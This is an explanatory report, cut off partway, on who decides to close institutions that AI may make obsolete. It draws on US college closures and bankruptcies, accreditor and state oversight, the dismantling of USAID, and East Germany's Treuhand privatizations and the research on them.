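# Who decides which institutions to wind down when AI makes them obsolete

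## What does it mean to wind down an institution that AI has made obsolete?

An institution is an organization with a continuing public or economic function, such as a school, college, government agency, firm or military base. Winding one down means ending it, or most of its work, in an orderly way. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work for which some institutions exist, from writing software to transcribing speech, so someone has to decide whether those institutions should continue. The decision affects employees, students and neighbors.

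### Forms of winding down

Closure is the plainest way to wind down an institution. Hampshire College, a liberal arts college in Massachusetts, shuts in December 2026, and *Experts say higher education is an industry in turmoil* (Marcus, 2026) describes a campus that was already mostly empty in October. In a merger, two institutions become one, as when Mills College in California joined Northeastern University in 2022. A sale can keep an institution running under a new owner, if there is a buyer. The chatbot company Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to look for one under court supervision, and the Character.AI Team (2026) told users in *An Update on Character.ai* that the platform would close if no workable bid came in.

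Shrinkage leaves the institution in place with less to do. *Amazon's 'Artificial Artificial Intelligence' Is Being Eaten by AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that Amazon decided to stop admitting new users to Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid digital tasks, from July 30, 2026. A transfer of functions moves the work elsewhere, and the original institution may disappear. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads and trucking, at the end of 1995 and passed its remaining duties to the Transportation Department. Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) recounts a commissioner's complaint that the agency's rules remained in force while nobody was responsible for revising or enforcing them.

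These forms overlap, and scholars count them differently. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed the research on why some public bodies survive and others do not, and found that the studies used different definitions and methods. An agency absorbed by a ministry may count as terminated under one definition but not under another.

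An institution is obsolete when others can perform all its functions, including the less visible ones, at least as well. A college teaches, but it may also be the largest employer in its town and have the only theater for miles. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey describe functions of universities, the press and the rule of law that a list of tasks would leave out, such as giving people the confidence to take intellectual risks and question the existing order. They argue that AI systems are likely to destroy such institutions by eroding expertise and isolating people from one another. If they are right, AI can ruin an institution without making it obsolete, because the need for it remains and nobody is meeting it. A shortage of money or students does not make an institution obsolete either, though it may well force it to close. Showing that an institution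 is obsolete requires evidence about its less visible functions, which few institutions record.

### Three separate questions

Arguments over closing an institution tend to mix three questions: whether it is still needed, who may close it, and what the people who lose by the closure deserve. Whether it is needed is largely a matter of fact about what it does and what else could do it. Who may close it depends on law and political authority. The decider is the person or body whose decision makes the closure happen, as distinct from those who give advice. What the losers deserve is a question of justice, and it remains unsettled even when everyone agrees on the other two. For example, a typist whose office has no more typing to do may still have a claim to notice, retraining or a pension.

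The end of the Interstate Commerce Commission shows how the legal authority to close an institution can be mistaken for a justification for closing it. Congress had the power to abolish the agency, but Gail McDonald, one of its commissioners, disputed the reasons for doing so. She told the Associated Press, as quoted in Government Executive, that the budget-cutters simply wanted to eliminate something and had picked "a small, weak agency". Whether or not she was right, Congress's legal authority did not answer her objection.

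### Why closures are politically hard

Closing an institution usually imposes large losses on a few people in one place and spreads the gains thinly over everyone else. Suppose a state of eight million people closes a campus with 500 employees and saves $40 million a year, or $5 per person. Hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $5, but the employees could lose their livelihoods, as could the landlords and shopkeepers who depend on them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have much to lose organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. This helps predict who will protest, but the protesters may still be right, since a campus can be worth more to the state than the money saved by closing it.

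College closures show how local the losses from winding down an institution can be. Solman (2026), in *Why small colleges are closing and the toll on students and communities*, reports that students, faculty and the surrounding community struggle to find a way forward after a school shuts. Marcus adds that creditors are having trouble selling or redeveloping the land and buildings that many closed colleges left behind. Towns where this happens are left with an empty site as well as the loss of an employer.

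Emotion and habit also make institutions hard to close. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, observed that scholars had mostly neglected the ending of public institutions because it is so unpleasant and politically difficult. He proposed giving agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programs and end the deficient ones, which would give the job of closure to the people most likely to oppose it. Closing agencies was still difficult forty years later. When President Trump proposed in 2017 to cut off all funding for 19 federal agencies, Government Executive's *Why It's So Hard to Shut Down a Government Agency* (2017) named Congress, logistical complexity and history as the obstacles, and noted that the agencies' defenders on Capitol Hill had long practice in making their case. Governments do still end agencies, most readily after power has changed hands.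 When a private institution runs out of money, by contrast, its creditors may leave the board little to decide.

### Legitimacy and its three sources

Somebody loses in nearly every closure, so the decider can seldom hope for agreement. Legitimacy requires only that people accept the decider's right to decide, even if they dislike the result. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf treats legitimacy as a relation between a decision and the people it affects. When vital interests and deep convictions are at stake, he argues, it may take very powerful arguments to keep people from disobedience or violent protest. Closures can take away people's livelihoods, which are vital interests, so they need more legitimacy than most decisions do.

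Schmidt (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, distinguishes three sources of legitimacy. The paper is about the European Union, but the distinction applies equally to a school board. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them. Throughput legitimacy comes from accountable policymakers and a transparent, inclusive and open process. Output legitimacy comes from the results. For a board that closes a school, input would mean that parents elected its members or took part in its deliberations. Throughput would mean that the board published its figures and dealt with objections to them, and output that the pupils ended up in a school at least as good. Schmidt notes a lively debate over how the three relate. That debate matters for closures because it bears on whether a well-run process can make up for a lost job.

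An outside observer can judge a decision by the standards of input, throughput and output, but whether the people affected accept it is a separate matter. Germany's coal commission brought organized interests together, and 27 of its 28 members backed the compromise, yet according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Why Germany's Coal Compromise Failed to End the Debate* (2021), it had little approval in the coal regions.

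### How researchers measure acceptance and distrust

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Surveys measure it by asking people whether the decider acted fairly and, separately, whether they like the outcome. People who dislike an outcome tend to think worse of the procedure too, so experiments that vary the procedure and hold the outcome fixed are more convincing.

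Voice, one part of procedure, is the chance for affected people to state their case to the decider before the decision is final. A public meeting after the vote does not count. The written record of voice includes the dates of hearings, the number of submissions and any changes the decider made afterwards. Surveys can show whether people felt anyone had listened.

Backlash is protest, hostile voting or political withdrawal that a closure causes. Researchers measure it by counting demonstrations and comparing vote shares and turnout before and after the closure. It is hard to show that the closure caused any change, because a place that loses its main employer has often been in decline, and its residents angry, for some time.

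Lasting distrust is lower trust in government, institutions or other people that is still measurable years after a closure. To detect it, researchers need surveys that repeat the same question over many years. They usually also need a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places affected by a closure with the change in places affected less or not at all. Suppose that over ten years, trust in government fell from 50% to 38% of residents in towns that lost a plant, and from 52% to 47% in similar towns that kept theirs. The drops are 12 points and 5 points, so the estimated effect of the closures is the 7-point difference. This estimate is valid only if trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns had no plant closed. Migration can also distort the result, because a survey of the town ten years later misses everyone who left.

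### How much of the pressure comes from AI

Demand for an institution's work can fall quickly. In fall 2026, undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges and by 12.3% at two-year colleges, and graduate enrollment fell by 10.4%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Undergraduate enrollment as a whole rose by 0.6%, so the drop in computing was not just part of a general decline. These figures may change, because only about 46% of institutions had reported and final numbers are due in January (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). But this was the second year of decline, after drops in fall 2025 of 8.1% among four-year undergraduates and 14.0% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing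 Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, told Michigan Public (2026) that the 2025 drop reflected both the rise of AI and a fall in international students. The economist Jacob Light, whose data cover 1,019 colleges, declines to name a cause. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* lists his five possible drivers: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, poorer preparation in mathematics, demographic shifts linked to immigration, and the rise of data science as a rival subject. AI could have contributed to the first two, but his data cannot separate them. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent computing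 graduates at about 7.1%, but this partly reflects the large number of students who had entered the field. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no general move away from the degrees most exposed to AI.

Falling enrollment does not by itself close a college or department. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that Neumont, a for-profit college in Salt Lake City, renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and went back to Neumont University in 2025. Larger colleges have less room to adjust. Faculty members at several of them told MarketWatch that their computing departments hired in a hurry around 2023 and now have more instructors than they need. Some of those instructors have tenure, so the colleges' obligations to their instructors have shrunk more slowly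 than the need for their work.

Whole colleges are closing too, though mostly for older reasons. The rate of closures and mergers reached nearly one every three weeks in 2025, and Marcus cites a Huron Consulting Group projection that 442 of 1,700 private nonprofit colleges are at risk of closing or merging within ten years. He gives the main cause as falling student numbers, a decline that began around 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared.

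Closures caused by AI alone are still hard to document. Mechanical Turk comes close, since it existed to supply human labor for tasks that computers could not yet do, but Amazon has restricted it rather than shut it. Relay, a start-up that sold tools for automating office work, closed after OpenAI, Google and other large companies built similar functions into their own products, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-стартапи та проєкти закриваються* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Relay was clearly displaced, but it was a young firm with no town that depended on it. When Southern New Hampshire University shut Kenzie Academy, a coding school, in 2023, it named AI as one of several reasons, and BestColleges' *The Rise and Fall(?) of Coding Bootcamps* also reports the view that AI is not to blame for such schools' troubles. The cause is hard to establish partly because institutions usually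 close for lack of money, which has many sources, and partly because whoever decides on the closure chooses which of them to announce, and a board may prefer to blame a new technology rather than its own past decisions.

### Why use older closures as evidence

Because AI has caused so few closures to study, the best evidence on how to decide comes from earlier waves of closures. An agency privatized or shut East Germany's state firms after 1990, commissions chose which US military bases to close, and other commissions planned the end of coal. Each wave involved many closures, and the way decisions were made varied markedly, from an agency acting largely from above to organized interests negotiating with each other. The East German and American closures also happened long enough ago to see whether distrust lasted or faded.

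These closures resulted from the collapse of a planned economy, the end of the Cold War and the effort to limit climate change, not from AI. Nobody ran a controlled test in which similar towns lost similar employers under different decision procedures. The cases differ in country, decade and available funding as well as in how the decisions were made. East Germans who lost their jobs in the early 1990s had also just lost their state and their currency, and any of these losses could explain low trust among them decades later.

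## Who closes institutions today?

No single authority closes institutions. Owners can shut a firm, a lender can leave an institution unable to continue, an accreditor can cut it off from public money, and a legislature can repeal the law that set it up. These deciders act for different reasons and have legal duties to different people. For example, several of them can act on one US college campus within a few months.

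### Owners and boards

A business usually closes because its owners no longer think it worth running. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, dissolving a corporation normally requires a board resolution and a majority of the shareholders' votes. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and employees have no vote. A federal law, the WARN Act, generally entitles workers at larger employers to 60 days' notice of a plant closing, but not to a hearing. German employees have more say, because in all but small firms the employer must negotiate with the works council, if staff have elected one, over how the closure happens and how employees are compensated. The council cannot forbid the closure.

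A private nonprofit college has no shareholders, and its trustees owe their duty to the college and its charitable purpose. They normally vote to close the college when they can no longer pay for that purpose. The University of Providence, a Catholic university in Great Falls, Montana, announced in October 2026 that it would close in August 2027. *University of Providence to Close* (Moody, 2026) reports operating losses in nine of the last ten fiscal years and a fall in enrollment from 957 in 2016 to 430. A health system had been giving the university up to $8.5 million a year, but it ran into financial trouble and told the university to become financially independent by December 2027. By June 2025 the university had less than $250,000 in cash. It restructured its programs, declared a financial emergency and looked for partners before deciding to close. The board chair also blamed the loss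 of permission to teach online in several states. Moody does not report AI as a cause.

Once trustees vote to close a college, its students and employees can do little in court, because enforcing a charity's purpose is mainly the job of the state attorney general. The attorney general may also have to approve the sale of the property. Bloomberg's *Shuttered New York College Finds Buyer for Upstate Campus Sale* (2025) reports that the $9.5 million sale of the campus of Cazenovia College in New York, which closed in 2023, needed this approval. Challenges to a closure occasionally succeed. After the board of Sweet Briar College in Virginia voted in 2015 to close it, a county attorney sued, alumnae raised money, and the state attorney general helped negotiate a settlement that kept the college open under new leadership.

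### Creditors and insolvency courts

US law does not let creditors force a charity into bankruptcy, so a college's lender cannot close it directly, but it can stop excusing broken loan terms. Anna Maria College, a Catholic college in Paxton, Massachusetts, raised $24.5 million in 2017 through bonds that Citizens Bank bought. Worcester Business Journal's *Anna Maria files for bankruptcy, blames closure on falling enrollment* reports that the terms required the college to keep at least $10 million in cash and investments it was free to spend, and to enroll at least 300 new full-time freshmen a year. Citizens waived or modified the terms in 2023 and 2024, but the college eventually defaulted, still owing about $17.7 million.

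The trustees decided to close the college. Their announcement, *A Message from President Sean J. Ryan and the Board of Trustees* (Ryan, 2026), came on April 23, a little over two weeks before the college's last commencement. It attributes the closure to the long decline in the number of college-age students, a drop in enrollment after the pandemic, several years of deficits, and the auditor's substantial doubt that the college could continue. It does not list AI as a cause. The board had consulted its lawyers, main lender and accreditor, as well as the state. The Sisters of Saint Anne, who founded the college, also took part in the discussions. Students are not listed among those consulted, and Higher Ed Dive reports that some told local media they felt blindsided.

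Anna Maria filed for bankruptcy in June, after teaching had ended. Colleges tend to close before they file because federal law cuts off student aid once they do. Saint Augustine's University, a historically Black university in Raleigh, filed in April 2026 while still open. *Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Filing of Saint Augustine's University*, a public guide from the court handling the case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, explains how duties change under Chapter 11, the part of the bankruptcy code meant for reorganization. The managers stay in charge, but they must act for the creditors and the bankruptcy estate as a whole, not merely for the institution. Most lawsuits and debt collection stop. The managers need the judge's approval to borrow, sell major assets or adopt a final plan. Creditors, including students with tuition claims and employees with unpaid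 wages, may question the managers under oath.

The right to take part therefore depends mainly on having a financial or legal claim. The town of Paxton is a creditor for the $134,415 that Anna Maria owed it, most of it to the police department, but losing its college gives the town no claim. The Roys, who claim a right to some of the college's property, objected to its sale and asked the judge to set aside the proceeds until the dispute is resolved, Higher Ed Dive reports. A party that loses in bankruptcy court can appeal to a higher federal court, but an appeal rarely undoes a completed sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

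A quick sale can help students in such a case. Anna Maria asked the court to let it sell its nursing program to nearby Assumption University for $1.1 million without inviting other bids, so that nursing students could continue their studies that fall. The college said its property had been appraised at well above its secured debt, but no bid for the whole 260 acres met its minimum terms. *Anna Maria College cancels campus bankruptcy auction over lack of bids* (Unglesbee, 2026) reports that the college called off the auction in October and planned to go ahead with the sale of a single 2.4-acre parcel.

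A court can also close an institution that is trying to survive. Bacone College in Oklahoma filed for bankruptcy hoping to stay open in some form. A federal official overseeing the case alleged "gross mismanagement", and a judge ordered the college into liquidation about a week later, according to Higher Ed Dive.

### Regulators and accreditors

US accreditors are private bodies that judge whether a college meets standards of quality and financial health. They cannot order a college to close, but students can use federal aid only at accredited colleges, and few colleges survive without that money. Saint Augustine's accreditor voted to revoke its accreditation over financial problems. The university stopped fighting that decision in court when it filed for bankruptcy, according to ABC11's *Saint Augustine's University files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, cites mounting debt*. In Montana, Providence's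 accreditor put the university on probation in the summer of 2026 and told it to write a teach-out plan for current students to finish their degrees. The university announced its closure a few months later. An accreditor's job is to apply its standards and protect students. Federal rules require it to let the college respond and appeal, but give the college's staff and town no such appeal.

Massachusetts has added an early-warning system. In April 2018, Mount Ida College announced that it would close after a failed merger attempt. *Identifying and Mitigating Risks* (Seepersad and Sesay, 2025) records that the closure affected 1,500 students, that no closure plan or transfer arrangements were in place, and that the state had received no information in advance. A 2019 law and the regulations that followed created the system, which runs on an annual cycle described in the Massachusetts Department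 of Higher Education's *Financial Assessment & Risk Monitoring*.

The cycle begins with a screening of every private college's finances between November and April. The New England Commission of Higher Education, the region's accreditor, screens the colleges it accredits and sends the results to the state. From June to October, colleges that may be in danger show the department their plans for reducing the risk. The department makes its determination in November and December. Its test is whether a college can keep operating and meet its obligations to current and admitted students through the rest of that academic year and all of the next, which is about 18 months. A college with a sufficient plan stays under observation. One without a sufficient plan may have to do three things:

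- write a contingency closure plan, which covers the refund of deposits and the safekeeping of student records
- post a bond or letter of credit to guarantee both
- notify the public.

Colleges must also tell the state at once about any known risk likely to close them, but the state keeps those reports confidential.

Public warnings have often come too late to be of much use. The Massachusetts Department of Higher Education issued its notice about Anna Maria College on April 10, 2026, 13 days before the college announced that it would close. In 2021, Becker College's board gave notice of closure 27 days after the state issued a statement about the college's finances. The department's notice about Hampshire College (Massachusetts Department of Higher Education, 2026) came a day after the trustees told the state, on April 13, 2026, that they would end teaching.

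*Massachusetts beefs up closure warnings for at-risk colleges* (Unglesbee, 2026) reports that the department announced a stricter rule in September 2026. By the end of each December, a college that might be unable to pay what it owes in the next 18 months will have to warn its students. The department also plans to hire outside finance experts as needed and to improve training for leaders of at-risk colleges.

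The main objection to early warnings is that they can bring on the closures they predict. Anna Maria's president, Sean Ryan, made a version of this argument in bankruptcy court, saying that warnings from the accreditor, the auditor and the state had led to closer federal oversight of student aid, which hurt enrollment. The college's other figures don't fit this account well. Spring enrollment was 7.5% higher than a year earlier, fall deposits were running ahead of past years, and donors gave $5.3 million after the problems became public. The April notice may still have done harm that these figures are too early to show. Under the rule, the state can demand a plan and warn students, but the trustees still vote on whether to close.

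### Boards of public systems

A public board usually decides whether to close a public college, acting on a proposal from the officials who run the system. In November 2026 Christopher Fiorentino, chancellor of Pennsylvania's State System of Higher Education (PASSHE), proposed closing the Mansfield campus of Commonwealth University by June 2028. According to *PASSHE Proposes Closure of Mansfield Campus* (Moody, 2026), the proposal was based on findings that enrollment at Mansfield had fallen by almost 72% since 2009 and that the campus lost nearly $8,000 per full-time student in 2025–26. Moody also mentions a shrinking number of young people and many institutions competing for them, but not AI. Fiorentino argued that the closure would help Commonwealth University succeed in the long run, which puts the university's interest ahead of the town's.

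Mansfield was a separate university until the system merged it with two others to form Commonwealth in 2022. Officials wrote at the time that "no institutions will be closed in this process". The merger now gives Mansfield some extra protection. A university in the system can ordinarily close its own branch campuses, but The Express' *Attempts to save Mansfield University begin* (2026) explains that an integrated university such as Commonwealth needs approval from the system's Board of Governors to do so. The board has 20 members, including three students with full votes.

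The board must still vote, and people can address it first. PASSHE's *Board of Governors Meeting Information* (2026) lists a 90-minute online session for public comment on December 14 and another on December 16, immediately before the board considers the closure. Anyone can also email the members. These comments count as voice because they come before the final decision. But the chancellor has ordered the university to deliver its plan for winding down the campus by December 8, before either session. Kenneth Mash, president of the faculty union, complained that the system had worked "clandestinely", without discussion at an open meeting of the board or of the university's trustees. Residents of the rural county around the campus call the plan "devastating" and "unfathomable", according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Move to close Commonwealth University-Mansfield campus draws pushback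 and ridicule* (2026). If the board approves the plan, opponents can lobby state legislators or argue in court that the board broke the law, but a court will not normally consider whether the campus was worth keeping.

Who makes the decision can change during the process. When Pennsylvania State University began reviewing up to 12 of its campuses for closure in February 2025, it said that its president would choose which to close. In April it announced that its governing board would approve the plan instead (Spotlight PA, 2025). Some faculty members objected that the university had not been open about its data and criteria. The trustees voted 25 to 8 to close seven campuses. WHYY's *Penn State trustees vote to close 7 branch campuses amid declining enrollments* describes hours of debate behind closed doors, followed by a public meeting of nearly two hours. School boards also vote to close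 public schools, as Chicago's did with about 50 schools in 2013.

### Legislatures

A legislature can abolish almost any public body it created, as Congress did with the Interstate Commerce Commission. The trigger may be a budget gap, a new majority or, in some US states, a sunset date on which an agency lapses unless legislators renew it. Legislators answer to voters, and no general rule specifies whose losses they must weigh. They often hold hearings, but the US Constitution does not require them to. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that people affected by a general measure have no right to be heard individually, because their protection is their power over those who make the rules. Courts can strike down a closure law that violates the Constitution, but otherwise the remedy is to elect different legislators.

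### Presidents and ministers

Ministers can usually close institutions they set up themselves, but they need the legislature's consent to abolish those established by statute. Some legal systems also require them to consult. The leading English standard comes from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Where a duty to consult applies, the decision-maker must consult while the proposal can still change, give enough reasons and time for a response, and conscientiously consider the answers. A court can cancel a decision made without these steps, but the decision-maker may then consult properly and reach the same result.

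The United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most of the country's civilian foreign aid, closed much faster. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that paused foreign development aid for a 90-day review but did not abolish the agency. Two weeks later, its headquarters had shut to staff and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had become its acting head. A team linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, was working inside its systems. In March, Rubio announced the end of 83% of its programs. USAID stopped running foreign aid on July 1, 2025, and the State Department took over what remained.

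The legal basis for closing USAID was weak. President Kennedy had set up the agency by executive order in 1961, but a 1998 law established it in its own right. That law gave President Clinton a brief opportunity to propose abolishing the agency, and he kept it. Later spending laws required the administration to consult Congress before any reorganization. The Trump administration relied on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs and on the secretary of state's authority over aid. In July 2025 Congress agreed to cancel about $8 billion in foreign aid, but it did not repeal the 1998 law.

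The courts slowed parts of the closure without stopping it. In March 2025 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that the way Musk and DOGE had dismantled USAID probably violated the Constitution. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. In July another federal judge, Carl Nichols, dismissed a case brought by unions for the agency's employees, ruling that such claims belonged before federal employment boards. The Supreme Court let stand an order to pay aid groups for work they had already done, but in September it allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion that Congress had approved. At the end of 2025 no court had finally settled whether a president may dismantle an agency established by statute. By then the staff had gone and most of the programs had ended, so a ruling in USAID's favor would not by itself have restored it. The people abroad who depended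 on its clinics and food aid had no vote and little prospect of being heard in an American court.

### Losses that no decider has to add up

Most of these decision-makers are responsible for one institution's solvency or one budget. A board of trustees considers whether its college can pay its bills, and a bankruptcy judge considers whether a sale serves the creditors. Legislators could take a wider view, but nothing obliges them to. This matters most when many institutions of the same kind close within a few years. More than 30 New England colleges closed or merged in the last decade, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Days after state warns of possible Anna Maria College closure*. In Pennsylvania, Penn State's trustees decided in 2025 to close seven campuses, the University of Valley Forge closed abruptly in the summer of 2026, and PASSHE's board is to vote on Mansfield in December.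 A different board is responsible for each decision. Mash warned that closing Mansfield would help create "higher-education deserts", but whether a region becomes one depends on the combined effect of all the closures.

Closures can harm professions in the same way. Suppose ten colleges in a region each close their computing department because AI has reduced demand for it. Each closure may make financial sense for the college, but together they may leave the region with nowhere to train the people who maintain its hospitals' computer systems.

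Pennsylvania has taken a small step toward involving more groups in planning for college closures. Its State Board of Higher Education has 21 members, including university leaders, faculty, students, legislators, and business and labor representatives. When the governor appointed them, WCCS Radio reported that the board was to deliver a report by mid-2026 on procedures for the "orderly closure" of colleges. This task does not give the board authority to decide which colleges close.

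No government appears to have given a commission, agency or court the job of deciding which institutions to wind down because of AI, or of assessing what a region or profession loses when AI causes many of them to close. A small local body with this job might have escaped notice, but for now the same boards, creditors, regulators and officials who handle other closures handle these too.

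## How did East Germany's privatization agency decide, and did it leave lasting distrust?

In 1990 Germany gave a single agency, the Treuhandanstalt ("trustee agency", or Treuhand), the power to wind down thousands of institutions. It took over almost all the state firms of the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state that joined West Germany in October of that year. Hager, Hennicke and colleagues (2022), in *Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash*, count about 8,500 firms at the start, with 4.1 million employees, or roughly one in four inhabitants. The number of firms later passed 12,000 as the agency split up large combines. By the time the Treuhand closed at the end of 1994, it had decided what would happen to nearly all of them.

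### A mandate to sell quickly

The GDR's last socialist government set up the agency in March 1990, just before the country's first free election. A law passed that summer defined its task: "Nationally owned property is to be privatized." According to *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk, 2023), the law called for privatization to be as fast and complete as possible, but it also required the agency to preserve and create jobs. Firms that could not compete had to be liquidated. These aims conflicted whenever a large firm was uncompetitive.

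Most firms were soon in that position, largely because of an exchange rate chosen by the federal government, not the agency. On July 1, 1990, the day the agency began work, the West German mark became the currency of the East. The two marks had previously exchanged at four to one, but the government set the new rate at one to one, which sharply raised production costs in the East. Economists had warned of massive job losses. Kellermann (2022) writes in *Trust we lost* that a majority of firms became unprofitable overnight. They also had outdated machinery and too many workers, and their export markets in the Soviet Union were collapsing. Mergele and colleagues cite an analysis of 183 major GDR enterprises in which production costs exceeded revenues at all but one.

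The agency answered to the federal finance ministry. Its supervisory board, with members from federal ministries, the eastern state governments, business associations and unions, appointed and monitored the executives. The ministry could also review decisions about the largest firms, but as far as Mergele and colleagues can reconstruct, it seldom did, so the agency usually made the decisions itself. For large firms, its executive board typically followed the advice of a steering committee of auditors, financial managers and bankers, whom the ministry paid.

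West Germans held most of the agency's posts. The headquarters alone needed about 2,000 people who knew how to run and sell companies, but even a major West German bank had no more than 25 privatization specialists. The agency ended up with a mix of recent graduates and managers close to retirement, who had to finish their work before its funding ran out at the end of 1994. Kellermann writes that East Germans resented having no say in their own economic fate.

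### From state firm to sale, return or liquidation

Each firm first became a company under private law, drew up an opening balance sheet and submitted a business plan. The Berlin headquarters generally handled firms with more than 1,500 employees, and fifteen regional branches handled the rest. The steering committee graded the headquarters firms from one (profitable and not in need of restructuring) to six (impossible to save by restructuring).

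The agency then looked for a buyer. It negotiated directly with investors, whereas some other countries leaving communism held large auctions or gave citizens vouchers for shares. Besides a price, it asked for promises about jobs and investment. In return it offered subsidies that often exceeded the price. It sold some firms for a symbolic one mark, and the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena came with 2.4 billion marks of public money.

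By Hager and colleagues' count, the agency sold 57% of the firms and liquidated the 28% for which it had found no buyer. The other 15% went back to owners whose property the Nazis or the GDR had seized, or to their heirs. These percentages exclude about 260 firms, mostly utilities, that stayed in public hands. Returns followed fixed criteria, so the agency decided only whether to sell or liquidate each remaining firm and, if it sold, which buyer to choose.

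Few East Germans had the money or credit to compete as buyers. By 1995, West Germans held majority stakes in 45% of the privatized firms in Mergele and colleagues' sample, and these firms had accounted for 56% of the sample's original jobs. Local managers did buy about 3,000 firms, most of them small. In Greifswald, a local bank had approved credit for two managers to buy the meat-processing firm they managed, but the agency sold it to a West German investor. Employees of a vehicle plant in Suhl went on strike and occupied the plant to support their own bid. The agency did not believe anyone could restructure the business successfully, and the plant later went into liquidation.

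When the agency closed, about 1.5 million of the original 4 million jobs remained, and unemployment in the East had risen from close to zero in 1989 to 15.7%. The federal government absorbed the agency's final loss, which Mergele and colleagues put at 256 billion marks (about €131 billion). Kellermann gives the deficit as roughly 200 million marks but almost certainly meant 200 billion, since the opening balance sheet alone showed a shortfall of 250 billion.

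Protest began in the agency's first year. Hager and colleagues cite a count of 1,032 protests in East Germany between 1990 and 1993, most of them against privatization. In March 1991, 60,000 people demonstrated. On April 1, an assassin shot and killed the agency's president, Detlev Rohwedder, at his home near Düsseldorf. The Red Army Faction, a West German left-wing terrorist group, claimed responsibility, but the police have never solved the murder.

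### The Bischofferode mine

A fight over a potash mine at Bischofferode in Thuringia came to symbolize all the others. The mine dated from 1909, exported its output and employed about 1,000 people. The agency decided to merge it with a West German competitor, Kali und Salz (K+S), which then decided to close it. In 1993 the miners occupied the mine and began an 81-day hunger strike that drew reporters from around the world. They also got into the Reichstag building in Berlin, where they demanded to see the papers from the sale negotiations. Their slogan was "Bischofferode is everywhere". The sale went through, and the mine closed soon afterwards.

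The miners believed that K+S was buying a rival to shut it down, which economists call a killer acquisition. It is still unclear how profitable the mine was. Without the papers, the miners could not check the agency's reasons, and the agency had already picked the buyer by the time they gained international attention. It was also hard to hold anyone responsible, because one body had sold the mine and another had closed it.

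Mergele and colleagues tested whether such purchases were common. If West Germans had generally bought eastern firms to get rid of them, those firms should have disappeared sooner than others. But among firms with similar initial productivity, those with West German majority owners were about 4 percentage points more likely to exist after ten years and 9 points more likely after twenty. West German buyers may have had better access to the best firms, which could explain part of the difference. The data also record ownership in 1995, so they may omit firms that buyers had already shut, as K+S had shut Bischofferode. The result makes it unlikely that killer acquisitions were the norm, but it doesn't establish whether Bischofferode was one.

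### How well the agency chose

An agency can treat people badly and still choose the right firms. Mergele, Lubczyk and Hennicke (2025) found in *The Big Sell*, the *Journal of Public Economics* version of their research, that the agency was more likely to sell the more productive firms, and that these firms were more likely to be in business 20 years later. They judged the selection as a whole by comparing it with others the agency could have made.

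They trained a machine-learning model on the firms that the agency sold. From features such as size, productivity and industry before the sale, the model learned to predict which firms would last ten years. It then estimated how many of the liquidated firms would have lasted if the agency had sold them instead. This allowed the economists to simulate an agency that sold the same proportion of firms, about 66%, but chose them differently. The 2023 version gives the results in detail:

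| Firms chosen for sale | Still operating after ten years | Jobs the survivors had at the outset |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's actual choice | 66.8% | 933,000 |
| The worst candidates | 55.5% | 754,000 |
| Those with the highest revenue per worker | 71.7% | 897,000 |
| The best candidates | 96.7% | 1,323,000 |

*35 years after reunification* (2025), a summary from RFBerlin, the institute where the research took place, states that the comparison relies on hindsight. The economists picked the best candidates using knowledge of which firms had survived, which nobody had in 1991, so much of the gap between 67% and 97% reflects information the agency lacked. The ranking by revenue per worker is a fairer standard, because the agency could have drawn it up at the time. The model is slightly optimistic and predicts that 71.3% of the firms actually sold would survive, almost the same as the 71.7%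 for that ranking, so the agency's system of committees and grades worked about as well as ranking firms by revenue per worker.

The simulation also assumes that the agency could have sold any firm if it had devoted enough time and staff to it. If many of the liquidated firms would have found no buyer on any terms, the agency could not have achieved the best case even with perfect foresight.

The Berlin headquarters' selection beat the productivity ranking, while the regional branches' selections fell short of it. The headquarters had more information and money, though it may also have had better firms to choose from. Moritz Lubczyk, one of the economists, gave the agency a 3, the German school grade for "satisfactory" (RFBerlin, 2025).

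Firms that survived did not necessarily keep their workers. Five years after the agency closed, the privatized firms employed on average about a third of their original workforce, counting closed firms as having no employees. In a 2020 survey cited by Mergele and colleagues, only 10% of East Germans called the agency's work successful. They had reason to object to the lost jobs, the western buyers and the secrecy as well as the choice of firms, and researchers have used election results to try to separate these reasons.

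### Privatization and the socialist vote

The GDR's ruling party survived reunification. It renamed itself the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS) in 1990, accepted democracy and remained socialist. Its share of the vote in the East rose from 11% in the federal election of December 1990 to nearly 20% in October 1994. Hager and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to test whether the agency had helped to revive the party.

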